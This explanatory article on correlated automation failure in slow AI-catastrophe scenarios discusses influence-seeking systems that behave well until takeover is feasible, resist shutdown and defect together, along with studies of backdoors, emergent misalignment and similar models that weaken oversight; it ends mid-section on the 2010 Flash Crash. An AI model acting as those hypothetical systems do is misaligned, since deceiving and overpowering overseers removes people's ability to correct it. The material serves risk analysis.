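# Correlated automation failure in slow accounts of AI catastrophe

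## The claim that automated systems could fail together

Correlated automation failure is a hypothesis about how people could lose control of a society that runs largely on artificial intelligence (AI). In this scenario, many automated systems fail at about the same time and people cannot repair the damage, though no single machine planned it. The phrase comes from *What failure looks like*, an essay that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. Christiano opened the essay by saying that failure would probably not look like one powerful, malicious system taking its makers by surprise and soon gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity.

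Christiano instead described a world that has already handed much of its work to machine learning, software that improves by trial and error on data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. In the first half of the essay, this software pursues measurable targets so effectively that human judgement gradually stops mattering. In the second half, some of it turns out to have been gathering influence all along, and a sudden breakdown leaves it in charge. He did not claim these worries were new. He wanted to show how they could play out under something like business as usual, so that people could argue about the basic risk separately from anything that might make it worse, such as a war or very rapid progress.

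### The terms

Both halves describe what happens if people fail to solve *intent alignment*. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained that an AI system has this property if it is trying to do what its operators want. An aligned system can still make mistakes, like a friend who goes out for oranges and comes home with tangerines by accident. Nor does competence make a system aligned, since a friend who knows the shops well might still pocket the money.

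A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reported crime is a proxy for actual crime, and a police force can lower the reported figure by preventing burglaries or by making them tedious to report.

An *influence-seeking system* is one whose behaviour tends to gain and keep control over resources and decisions. For example, an official might do careful work for years only because it brings promotion. His work looks the same as an honest colleague's until something else brings promotion faster. Some early readers misunderstood the word "influence", including an article in Vox that took it to mean skill at persuading people. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out the mistake in a comment under the essay, which he also thought understated how violent the end state could be. Christiano agreed with him and said that he counted control of the military as a central example.

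A system is *off-distribution* when it meets conditions unlike those of its training. A skilled driver who learned in a city without winters is off-distribution on an icy road.

Takeoff is the passage from AI that has a small effect on the world to AI that has an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it would be gradual, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI before anybody builds the real thing, and the slightly worse version would already transform the world. According to the research group AI Impacts, he counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. World output has lately grown by something like 3% a year, a pace that takes over two decades to double it, so a slow takeoff in this sense would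 still be faster than any economic change on record. AI Impacts also notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom kept the word "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries. Christiano's story needs a gradual takeoff because people must have time to install AI everywhere before it can overpower them.

### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's account of proxies (Part I of the essay) starts from the claim that trial and error is powerful where results are easy to measure over a short period, and much weaker elsewhere. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's reactions and use it to find the message most likely to persuade him. If she instead wants to help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, she can't measure the result in time to learn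 from it, so she has to understand the problem.

People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure. Machine learning widens the gap because it can test an enormous number of strategies against a measurable goal but helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. Christiano wrote that people's thinking and discussion about the future they want is now a strong force in steering society, but that it grows weaker by comparison as reasoning developed through trial and error improves.

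He then applied this argument to several institutions. Companies would deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, and eventually the easiest way to profit would mostly be to manipulate consumers, capture regulators, extort and steal. Police forces would reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable firms and try to use the money to change the world, while advisers misled them into thinking they had changed it. Legislation would become very good at appearing to address problems.

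In this account, people at first notice each of these problems and fix it, by improving the proxy or adding a rule against a particular abuse. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people leave those to trial and error as well, and the repair process then has a measurable target of its own. In the end, millions of automated optimisers, each with a simple goal, oppose attempts at large-scale reform. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a time and partly because the problems resemble familiar ones such as corporate lobbying.

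Tobias Baumann, commenting under the post, doubted that AI makes this problem worse, because human organisations already chase whatever they can measure and a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that most machine learning consists of trying things and doing more of what works, and that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, not necessarily a permanent feature of AI. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, somewhat expected the problem to solve itself, because people would use capable AI to strengthen their own reasoning. Both objections depend on whether AI comes to help with hard-to-measure questions as quickly as with measurable ones, and the essay gives no evidence on that.

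The changes in this half of the story happen slowly. Later writers developed it into the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Correlated failure would then happen in a society that depends on systems it no longer understands and has lost the habit of correcting.

### How training could select for influence-seeking

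Part II of the essay concerns the kinds of system that training produces. Training tries out a vast number of policies, or ways of turning observations into actions, and keeps those that score well. Suppose that some of these policies understand the world in detail and that one of them seeks influence for itself. That policy has a reason to score well, because developers deploy and copy systems that do. Nobody can distinguish it by score alone from a policy that pursues the intended goal.

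One reader found this circular. About four years after the post, Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy that wants a great many paperclips in the very long run. The policy can reason that low training error is the way to get paperclips, so it achieves low error and training keeps it. Almost any goal would lead to the same behavior if it reaches far enough into the future for influence to be worth having.

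Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would come across influence-seeking policies. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a policy might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. If it still understands the intended goal imperfectly at that point, though, a small push towards influence-seeking would raise its score just as well as a small improvement in its understanding. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a determined effort to prevent it.

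The essay argues from how training works and reports no experiment. The weak point of the argument is probably the claim that influence-seeking does not reduce performance. Jan Kulveit suggested in a comment that influence-seeking policies might need more computation than straightforward ones, in which case training that penalises computation would tend to remove them. John Maxwell brought up a system trained on a boat-racing game, which circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race as its designers intended. He argued that an influence-seeking system would have finished the race to look reliable. Christiano replied that he was mainly thinking of influence-seeking patterns that arise inside a system and spread there because they are good at spreading, much as organisms do, rather than of systems that receive a goal and work out that influence serves it.

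Once such patterns exist, they are hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Christiano called the means of suppressing these patterns "immune systems" and argued that they work only while they understand more than the thing they suppress. When AI outthinks people, the immune system has to be automated too, and its training can have the same problem.

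In the meantime, the influence-seekers earn money for their owners and give sound advice, because being useful is how they gain influence. Occasionally one fails badly: an automated company runs off with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. Christiano thought people would broadly understand the danger but find its size hard to estimate and the remedies expensive, so they might wait for a *warning shot*, a limited failure that shows them the danger while they can still act. If people are good at catching small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to learn from.

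Zack Davis, reviewing the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2019, compared this half to the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when a system that behaved well while weak stops behaving well. In Christiano's version, the turn happens piecemeal in many systems across society.

### The failure itself

The sudden part takes up only a few paragraphs near the end of *What failure looks like*. Taken apart, it has six steps:

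1. People come to depend on automated systems in the economy, law enforcement and defence. In the interview with Filan, Christiano compared the result to having ten bad employees for every human being. He gave two reasons why people could not easily take the work back. Nothing else would do it as efficiently, and the systems might by then control the very machinery that people would use to reassign it.
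2. Society arrives at a stage where, in his words, "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure".
3. The incentives of influence-seeking systems change. Until now, good behaviour brought them influence. From here on they stand to gain more from what they would control after a catastrophe, and they stop behaving as people intended.
4. A shock comes during some period of vulnerability, such as a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.
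5. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock. Their failure enlarges the disturbance, which pushes more systems further from the conditions of their training, and those start to fail as well. Frightened people and collapsing institutions probably make it worse.
6. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems are still there, and they are sophisticated enough that people probably cannot get rid of them. This, for Christiano, is the key difference from an ordinary accident or war, which might look much the same while it was going on.

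These steps need not happen strictly in order. Christiano expected the catastrophe to fall in a vulnerable period because that would be when recovery first became impossible. The shock in step 4 may therefore be what takes society past the point in step 2. A country that could have shut down its automated supply chains in peacetime might be unable to do so during a war. In that case, steps 2 to 4 happen almost together, and the systems' incentives change when the shock arrives.

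Steps 3 and 5 also describe two different kinds of failure, which the essay does not distinguish. Step 5 describes *breakdown*, in which the systems malfunction because conditions have moved away from their training, and none of them needs to aim at the result. Step 3 describes *defection*, in which the systems stop cooperating with people because stopping now serves their own ends. Breakdown requires only that the systems be brittle, while defection requires that they can judge when good behaviour no longer serves them. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe.

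The phrase "correlated automation failure" appears only once in the essay, in the sentence that step 2 is based on, and Christiano did not define it. It can be defined broadly as many automated systems failing in the same period, either because of a shared cause or because one failure sets off others. If a manufacturer fits the same faulty brake to a hundred thousand cars, the brakes may fail in many places in the same week though no car has touched another, because the failures have a *common cause*. A motorway pile-up is a *cascade*, since the cars may all be sound and each crash happens because of the one in front. Step 5 is also a cascade, while step 3 is closer to a common cause, since the same change in circumstances alters the incentives of every influence-seeker at once.

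Christiano (2023) later explained the correlation more fully in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He described a world in which AI systems run warehouses and data centres, write most code, conduct complicated litigation and would fight any war. One misbehaving system is generally not a problem there, because other systems would oppose it or alert people to it. Every system does best to behave well until a takeover becomes possible, which happens for all of them at the same time. Even then, joining in makes sense for each system only if the others do too. He compared this to a human revolt or coup, and again gave war as an example of a shock that could set it off. Malfunction plays almost no part in this version, in which failures spread because each defection makes the next one look more likely to succeed.

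### What Christiano took for granted

The story assumes that people fail to solve intent alignment, but Christiano wrote in comments in 2019 that in his median outcome they solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they did fail, he expected that they would typically have solved enough of the problem to avoid the most overt disasters, at least for a long while, and he set out to describe those cases.

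It also assumes that people deploy AI broadly before anything goes badly wrong. A faster takeoff makes this less likely, and for a fast enough takeoff Christiano's expectations were closer to the caricature he had begun with. He thought the basic problems would be the same but would unfold inside one AI laboratory rather than across the world.

Christiano did not present the two halves of his essay as a full list of dangers. Wei Dai, who often writes about these questions, replied with five more scenarios, including AI propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane and AI-run economies that merge into one. Dai worried that a vivid story about one risk would make readers forget the others. Christiano thought two of the five, the merging economies and a sudden jump in capability, would worsen the risks he had described. He treated the other three as separate problems that good intent alignment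 might help people solve. The exchange was long enough that Ben Pace wrote a summary in 2020, which by his account cut the essay by half and the comments by more than 90%.

Christiano's conclusion does not depend on the cascade either. He described a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but the response passes through the same systems. Influence-seekers might also take control legally, or by manipulation. He wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", which applies to the six steps above. He was more confident in the broader claim that if machine learning routinely produces influence-seekers and people cannot select against them, things will probably go badly. In the 2023 talk he called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put outcomes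 of this kind at "tens of percent rather than, like, very likely". He also said that if the underlying problems are real, clear experimental evidence of them would probably turn up in advance.

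## Why many AI systems would fail at the same time

Christiano's story requires a great many automated systems to fail in the same period. How likely that is depends far more on whether the failures have a common cause than on how often each system fails.

### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose a country relies on 1,000 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in any given month. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from real systems.) If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail in a typical month, and the number is rarely far from ten. The chance that 30 or more fail in the same month is about one in five million. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

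Now suppose that half of each system's risk comes from a single flaw they all share. Each month there is a 0.5% chance that something triggers the flaw and every system fails. Each system also has about a 0.5% chance each month of failing for its own reasons. The average is still ten failures a month, but most months have about five and a rare month has 1,000. The chance of at least one such month within five years is 1 − (1 − 0.005)⁶⁰, or about 26%.

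More generally, let p be each system's monthly chance of failing, β the share of that risk that is common to all the systems, and T the number of months. The chance that they all fail together at least once is then approximately

1 − (1 − βp)ᵀ

Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. With p at 1% and T at 60 months, it makes the following difference:

| Share of each system's risk that is common to all | Average failures a month | Chance that all 1,000 fail together within five years |
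|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | practically zero |
| 1% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 6% |
| 50% | 10 | 26% |
| 100% | 10 | 45% |

The formula does not include the number of systems, so the country can't reduce this risk by running more copies as backups. Ordinary maintenance may not reduce it either. If engineers eliminated every independent failure but left the shared flaw in place, the average number of failures would fall from ten a month to five, but the chance of a total failure would stay at 26%. Somebody who had seen only ordinary months would count about five failures in each and estimate each system's monthly risk at 0.5%, half its true value.

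The calculation is crude because a real flaw would seldom take down every system, the monthly risk would not stay constant, and people who noticed a partial failure might fix the flaw before it caused a larger one. For many systems to fail together, they must also share a weakness and meet its trigger at about the same time. Two copies of a program with the same bug don't crash on the same day unless both receive the input that triggers it.

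### What the systems can have in common

AI systems can come to share weaknesses or triggers in several ways:

- Many deployed systems are copies with the same weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. An input that reliably misleads one copy will mislead the rest.
- Systems with different weights may come from one base model. Developers often make a specialised system by fine-tuning, which means training an existing general model a little further on examples of the task. A weakness in the original can survive in its descendants.
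- Rival developers train on much of the same public text, so models that they build separately can pick up the same errors.
- Firms that rent a model from one supplier all lose it if the supplier has an outage.
- An update can reach every customer within hours, as a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024 when it crashed millions of Windows computers.
- An attacker who finds a text that defeats one copy's safeguards can try it on all of them, and can choose the moment.

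An outage is easy to see, and people usually fix it by restoring the service. Copies of an AI system that share bad judgement keep running and may look healthy. Christiano's scenario depends mainly on shared bad judgement, because the systems in it keep working after they stop doing what people want. Shared weights, base models and training data therefore matter most, and the scenario depends heavily on how similar future AI systems turn out to be.

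### How alike advanced systems will be

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that AI systems would probably be very alike. He called this a homogeneous takeoff and treated it as separate from the speed of progress. Even if progress were slow and many organisations were competing, the systems could still have much the same structure and alignment.

Hubinger argued that training the first advanced system will probably take far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has paid for the training can run many copies cheaply and fine-tune them for new uses. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license a copy than to train a competitor. Some will want their own anyway, such as a government that doesn't trust a rival state's AI, but they will probably copy the method that has already worked because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers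 will then use the first systems to help build the next ones, which he expected to end up with similar alignment. Eventually training will become cheap enough for smaller and more reckless groups, but he thought their systems would by then be too far behind the best to pose an existential risk.

If Hubinger is right, AI systems will probably be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned, depending largely on whether the first advanced system is aligned. He concluded that a warning shot from a deceptive system was unlikely. He recalled that Christiano, in conversation, had also expected systems to be relatively similar in alignment.

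One commenter used military aircraft to argue that AI systems will have similar designs. Air forces in the First World War nearly all flew cloth-covered biplanes, and in the Second they flew metal monoplanes, because competitors with the same problem tend to settle on similar designs. Another commenter pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two quite different bombs at once because its scientists weren't sure which would work better. The aircraft comparison also depends on how broad a category one considers. Fighter planes of a given year look alike, but vehicles in general do not, and society may end up with as many uses for AI as it has for vehicles.

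Rohin Shah objected that Hubinger had treated several kinds of similarity as one. The cost of training and the advantages of copying are reasons to expect different systems to use the same algorithms, but not the same fine-tuning data, and Shah thought that a system's alignment depends a good deal on its fine-tuning. Developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, for many different tasks. Shah still expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but only because people would put effort into aligning them.

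Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Once a system is general enough to do everything people need, he argued, fine-tuning mostly picks out which task it should do. Changing the task won't change whether the system is trying to do what people ask or pursuing some substitute goal. Shah asked whether this was already true of GPT-3. Hubinger thought it would become true when a system was a fairly coherent *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, though he was quite uncertain. They were left disagreeing about whether systems would become mesa-optimisers, which Shah doubted.

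Later experiments give some support to each of these arguments. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a *backdoor*, which made it misbehave if and only if its prompt contained a certain trigger. Standard safety training, even with several methods combined, could fail to remove the backdoor. A flaw this persistent in a base model might survive in many models adapted from it for different jobs, as Hubinger's argument requires.

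At first sight, the other experiment favours Shah, because it shows that a little fine-tuning can change a system's alignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in a wide range of other areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. But Dung and Mai also cite work that traces the effect to internal representations of "evil" personas, which the models had formed during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If that is right, models built from the same base may share a susceptibility to emergent misalignment even while they behave differently, and the same bad fine-tuning data could misalign many of them.

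### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure similarity more directly by checking whether existing models get the same questions wrong. Counting every agreement would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree most of the time by both being right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. On HELM, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.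 Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X, agreed on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because question writers include wrong options that look right, and these could attract models that have nothing else in common. Comparing pairs of models with one another is more informative. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and about 8 points higher for pairs with the same architecture (the general plan of the network). More accurate models agreed more often even after the researchers allowed for these factors. The best models from rival firms may therefore be converging on the same errors without copying each other, so competition may not produce variety.

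Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their score, CAPA, compares how much two models agree with how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models would, and a higher score means that they make more similar mistakes. The calculation uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This was also true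 within individual subject areas, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

These results matter for the automated "immune systems" that Christiano expected people to need, because an overseer with the same blind spot as the system it checks will tend to approve the resulting mistakes. Developers already use language models to grade the output of other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade, without an answer key, 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model only 41%.

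AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies, on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They were just as high on the 414 questions left after excluding any whose answers might have leaked into the training data. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Correlations between human forecasters' errors typically range from 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is loose because those figures come from separate research, and any group of competent forecasters will be wrong together about an event that surprises everyone.

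Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When the firms used a varied set of language models, around 20% got none. The researchers noted that some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but using different models did not give applicants 20 independent chances.

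All of this evidence concerns quiz answers, forecasts and job applications. It is relevant to catastrophe only if whatever makes models share small errors also makes them share dangerous ones, which none of these experiments tested.

### Errors that differ from copy to copy

Copies of one model don't always do the same thing, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. This could make failures less correlated than the shared weights suggest. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They gave the same model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

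error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a system's error that recurs across attempts, such as a preference for one particular wrong answer, and variance is the scatter between attempts. If an operator averages the answers of several copies, the variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of copies, but the bias stays the same. An experiment that averaged groups of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions confirmed this. If an error were half bias and half variance, averaging 32 copies would remove nearly all of the variance and none of the bias.

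In every model Hägele and colleagues tested, the random share of the error grew as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a smaller random share on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

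Many copies can fail together even if their errors are random. Random errors would mean a smaller β in the formula above, but they are independent only for a given task. Suppose that a crisis puts 1,000 copies in a situation so strange that each has a 60% chance of blundering. Every copy may blunder in its own way, but about 600 of them will fail in the same week. That would be enough for a breakdown of the kind Christiano described.

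Averaging also helps only where someone can collect several answers before acting on one. Hägele and colleagues point out that a system acting in the world usually can't undo a step and try again. Their tasks had clear right answers, such as code that had to pass a set of tests, so they thought the models were unlikely to have learned the wrong target. They worry that when developers train a model on a poor proxy, consistent error will come to dominate as capability grows, because other errors shrink while the fault in the target remains. The first half of Christiano's essay describes this situation.

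### Safety techniques that fail together

Developers combine several safety techniques, an approach called defence in depth, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Shared flaws can undermine this approach. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, in a system that is safe as long as one of them works. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If whatever defeats one technique defeats them all, the chance is 10%, the same as with one technique. If half of each technique's risk comes from a condition that defeats them all, the overall risk is about 5%, so the nine extra techniques only halve it.

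Dung and Mai then checked seven alignment techniques, some in use and others only proposed, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, an early tendency to deceive, collusion between AI systems, and the possibility that judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they prefer. A variant replaces the human raters with an AI system. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai found that all three fail under almost the same conditions, because each starts from a pretrained model and adjusts it using feedback. The three differ on only one of the seven conditions, where human feedback has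 the advantage of giving AI systems no opportunity to collude. Using all three therefore gives a developer much less protection than three techniques that fail independently would.

Other combinations overlap less. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Dung and Mai judge that these two techniques cover nearly all of each other's weaknesses, but both are vulnerable to the possibility that a model may generalise dangerously from its training to new situations. Six of the seven techniques share this weakness, which is essentially the off-distribution failure in Christiano's cascade. A shock that puts systems in unfamiliar conditions could therefore defeat several safeguards together.

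The seventh technique is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong reason not to use it. Iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems, also avoids most of the listed problems but is expensive. Competing firms are thus least likely to adopt the techniques that overlap least with current practice, and Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.

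They call their analysis exploratory, and they based it on reasoning about published work rather than on tests. Some of their verdicts are debatable. They acknowledge that systems built with iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks the technique as free of both problems. They also do not estimate how likely any of the conditions is, so their list can't be used to calculate β.

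### Using different models

Using different models can reduce the risk that all systems fail at once. In the example of 1,000 systems, suppose that half run on one model and half on another, and that each model has a separate flaw with a 0.5% chance of causing failure in any month. The chance that both halves fail in the same month at some point within five years is about 0.15%, compared with 26% for a single shared flaw. But the chance that at least one half fails rises to about 45%, so using two models is worthwhile only if society can cope with losing half its systems. The benefit also shrinks quickly if the models aren't independent. If a tenth of each model's 0.5% risk comes from a flaw they share, the chance of a total failure is about 3%.

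Differences between models can also help with supervision. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model tended to gain more on tasks where the two had differed more beforehand. This correlation remained after correcting for the gap in accuracy between the two models, but it was much weaker.

Choosing models that really differ is harder than choosing different brands. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to do it without access to a model's internals. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text. Two texts share patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After correcting for how often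 each character occurs, they treated the remaining difference between two models' texts as a sign of how differently the models produce text.

They then gave the same models ten unrelated benchmarks and compared all 703 pairs. To account for decoys, they used the other 36 models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. Pairs that differed more by their measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning). Pairs that merely gave answers with different meanings had no such advantage. Excess agreement on wrong answers, where zero is the chance level, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so about half of it remained even in the most varied pairs among these 38 models. No one has shown that deliberately combining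 dissimilar models makes a system more reliable. Tieman and Markou only observed existing pairs and left that experiment for later.

Different models can also depend on the same supplier. Tieman and Markou reached 29 of their 38 models through one routing service, OpenRouter, so an outage there would have cut off access to all 29 at once, however different their mistakes were.

Diversity costs money, for the same reasons that led Hubinger to expect little diversity. It can also reduce quality. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms that used language models were best at hiring the strongest applicants when they used the latest model from each of several companies, although those models were more alike than a random selection. Applicants who found jobs got ones they preferred more when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.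 An individual firm therefore has little reason to pick a weaker model for the sake of variety, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

Developers also don't know how to make AI systems differ enough from one another. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough, and they say that how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable is an open problem. Variety might be a disadvantage if the first advanced system were aligned, since copies of it could then be safer than a mix of competing systems.

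Using a variety of AI systems also does little to prevent defection, because a chance to take over would be open to every influence-seeking system at once, whatever its weights, training or supplier.

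## How a local shock could spread through automated systems

Systems that share no weights, supplier or training data can still fail together if they depend on one another. Suppose a forecasting system wrongly predicts that demand for insulin will collapse. The warehouse system cancels its orders, the factory's system cuts production, and hospitals run short a few weeks later, although only the forecast was wrong. *What failure looks like* relies on this kind of spread to explain how a local problem becomes a catastrophe, but covers it in only about four sentences.

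### What the shock does

The triggers Christiano names (a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack) would start the failure by putting some systems in conditions that their training didn't cover. They would also make the damage harder to repair. When an earthquake cuts roads and destroys sensors, a logistics system has to plan from readings unlike any in its training data, while the engineers who would normally correct it are busy elsewhere. A cyberattacker can attack the backups as well as the main systems. In a war, a government would probably be least willing to switch off its automated defences when their behaviour was hardest to predict.

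The trigger doesn't have to be very large. In the three cases below, the triggers were a big sale on a volatile afternoon, a file missing from one server, and a transformer that disconnected automatically on an ordinary spring day.

### When a failure grows and when it dies out

In Christiano's cascade, a failing system disrupts others by sending them outputs unlike anything in their training data, such as unusual prices, forecasts or instructions. Frightened people cause further failures when savers empty their accounts, staff stay at home, and suppliers stop delivering because they no longer expect contracts to be honoured.

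Whether this grows depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If k systems depend on each system, and each dependent has a chance q of failing when its supplier fails, the average number is

R = k × q

R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is similar to the quantity epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. If each system has five dependents, and each dependent has a 10% chance of failing when that system fails, R is 0.5. One failure then causes half a failure on average, which causes a quarter, and so on, so the cascade averages two failures in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). If the chance is 30%, R is 1.5. After ten rounds about 170 systems have failed on average, and the number keeps growing until the cascade starts to run out of systems to reach.

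The dividing line is R = 1, which for five dependents means a 20% chance of the failure spreading to each one. Accidents don't get much worse until a society is close to that line. At 16% a failure takes down five systems on average, and at 19% it takes down 20. A system with 20 dependents needs only a 5% chance to reach R = 1, so a society can cross the line by connecting more of its systems to the same few services, even if none of them becomes less reliable.

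A shock raises q because conditions are already strange when the bad input reaches the dependents. A purchasing system might reject an absurd price under normal conditions but accept it when fuel costs and delivery times look absurd too. If the shock raises q from 10% to 30%, a failure that would have stopped at two systems can now grow. A shock also tends to start several failures at once. Even when R is 1.5, a single failure dies out by luck about a third of the time, but if ten start separately, the chance that all ten die out is about one in 90,000.

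The model leaves out repair time, which strongly affects R. Suppose that each hour of bad output gives each dependent a 10% chance of failing. If operators stop the faulty system after one hour, R is 0.5. If they need four hours, the chance rises to 34% and R to 1.7. They have a little over two hours to stop the system before R exceeds 1 and the failure starts to grow. Buffers such as spare stock or cash reserves lengthen that time, and people who notice an odd instruction and refuse to act on it lower q directly.

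Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It treats q as fixed, whereas in Christiano's account every failure makes conditions stranger for the systems that remain. R could therefore start below 1 and rise above it if enough systems fail at the beginning. The model also assumes that dependents fail independently, which they won't if they run on the same AI model.

I know of no measurement of R for an automated economy. Famous accidents can't provide one, because people investigate the failures that spread far more often than the ones that stopped. But these accidents do show what makes R rise and how quickly somebody has to act.

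### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares respectively. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers.

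At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. An E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the Los Angeles Times (2010), officials confirmed that the seller was Waddell & Reed. The company used a program set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time.

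High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that arbitrage traders, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures and a large fund that tracks the same index each fell about 3%.

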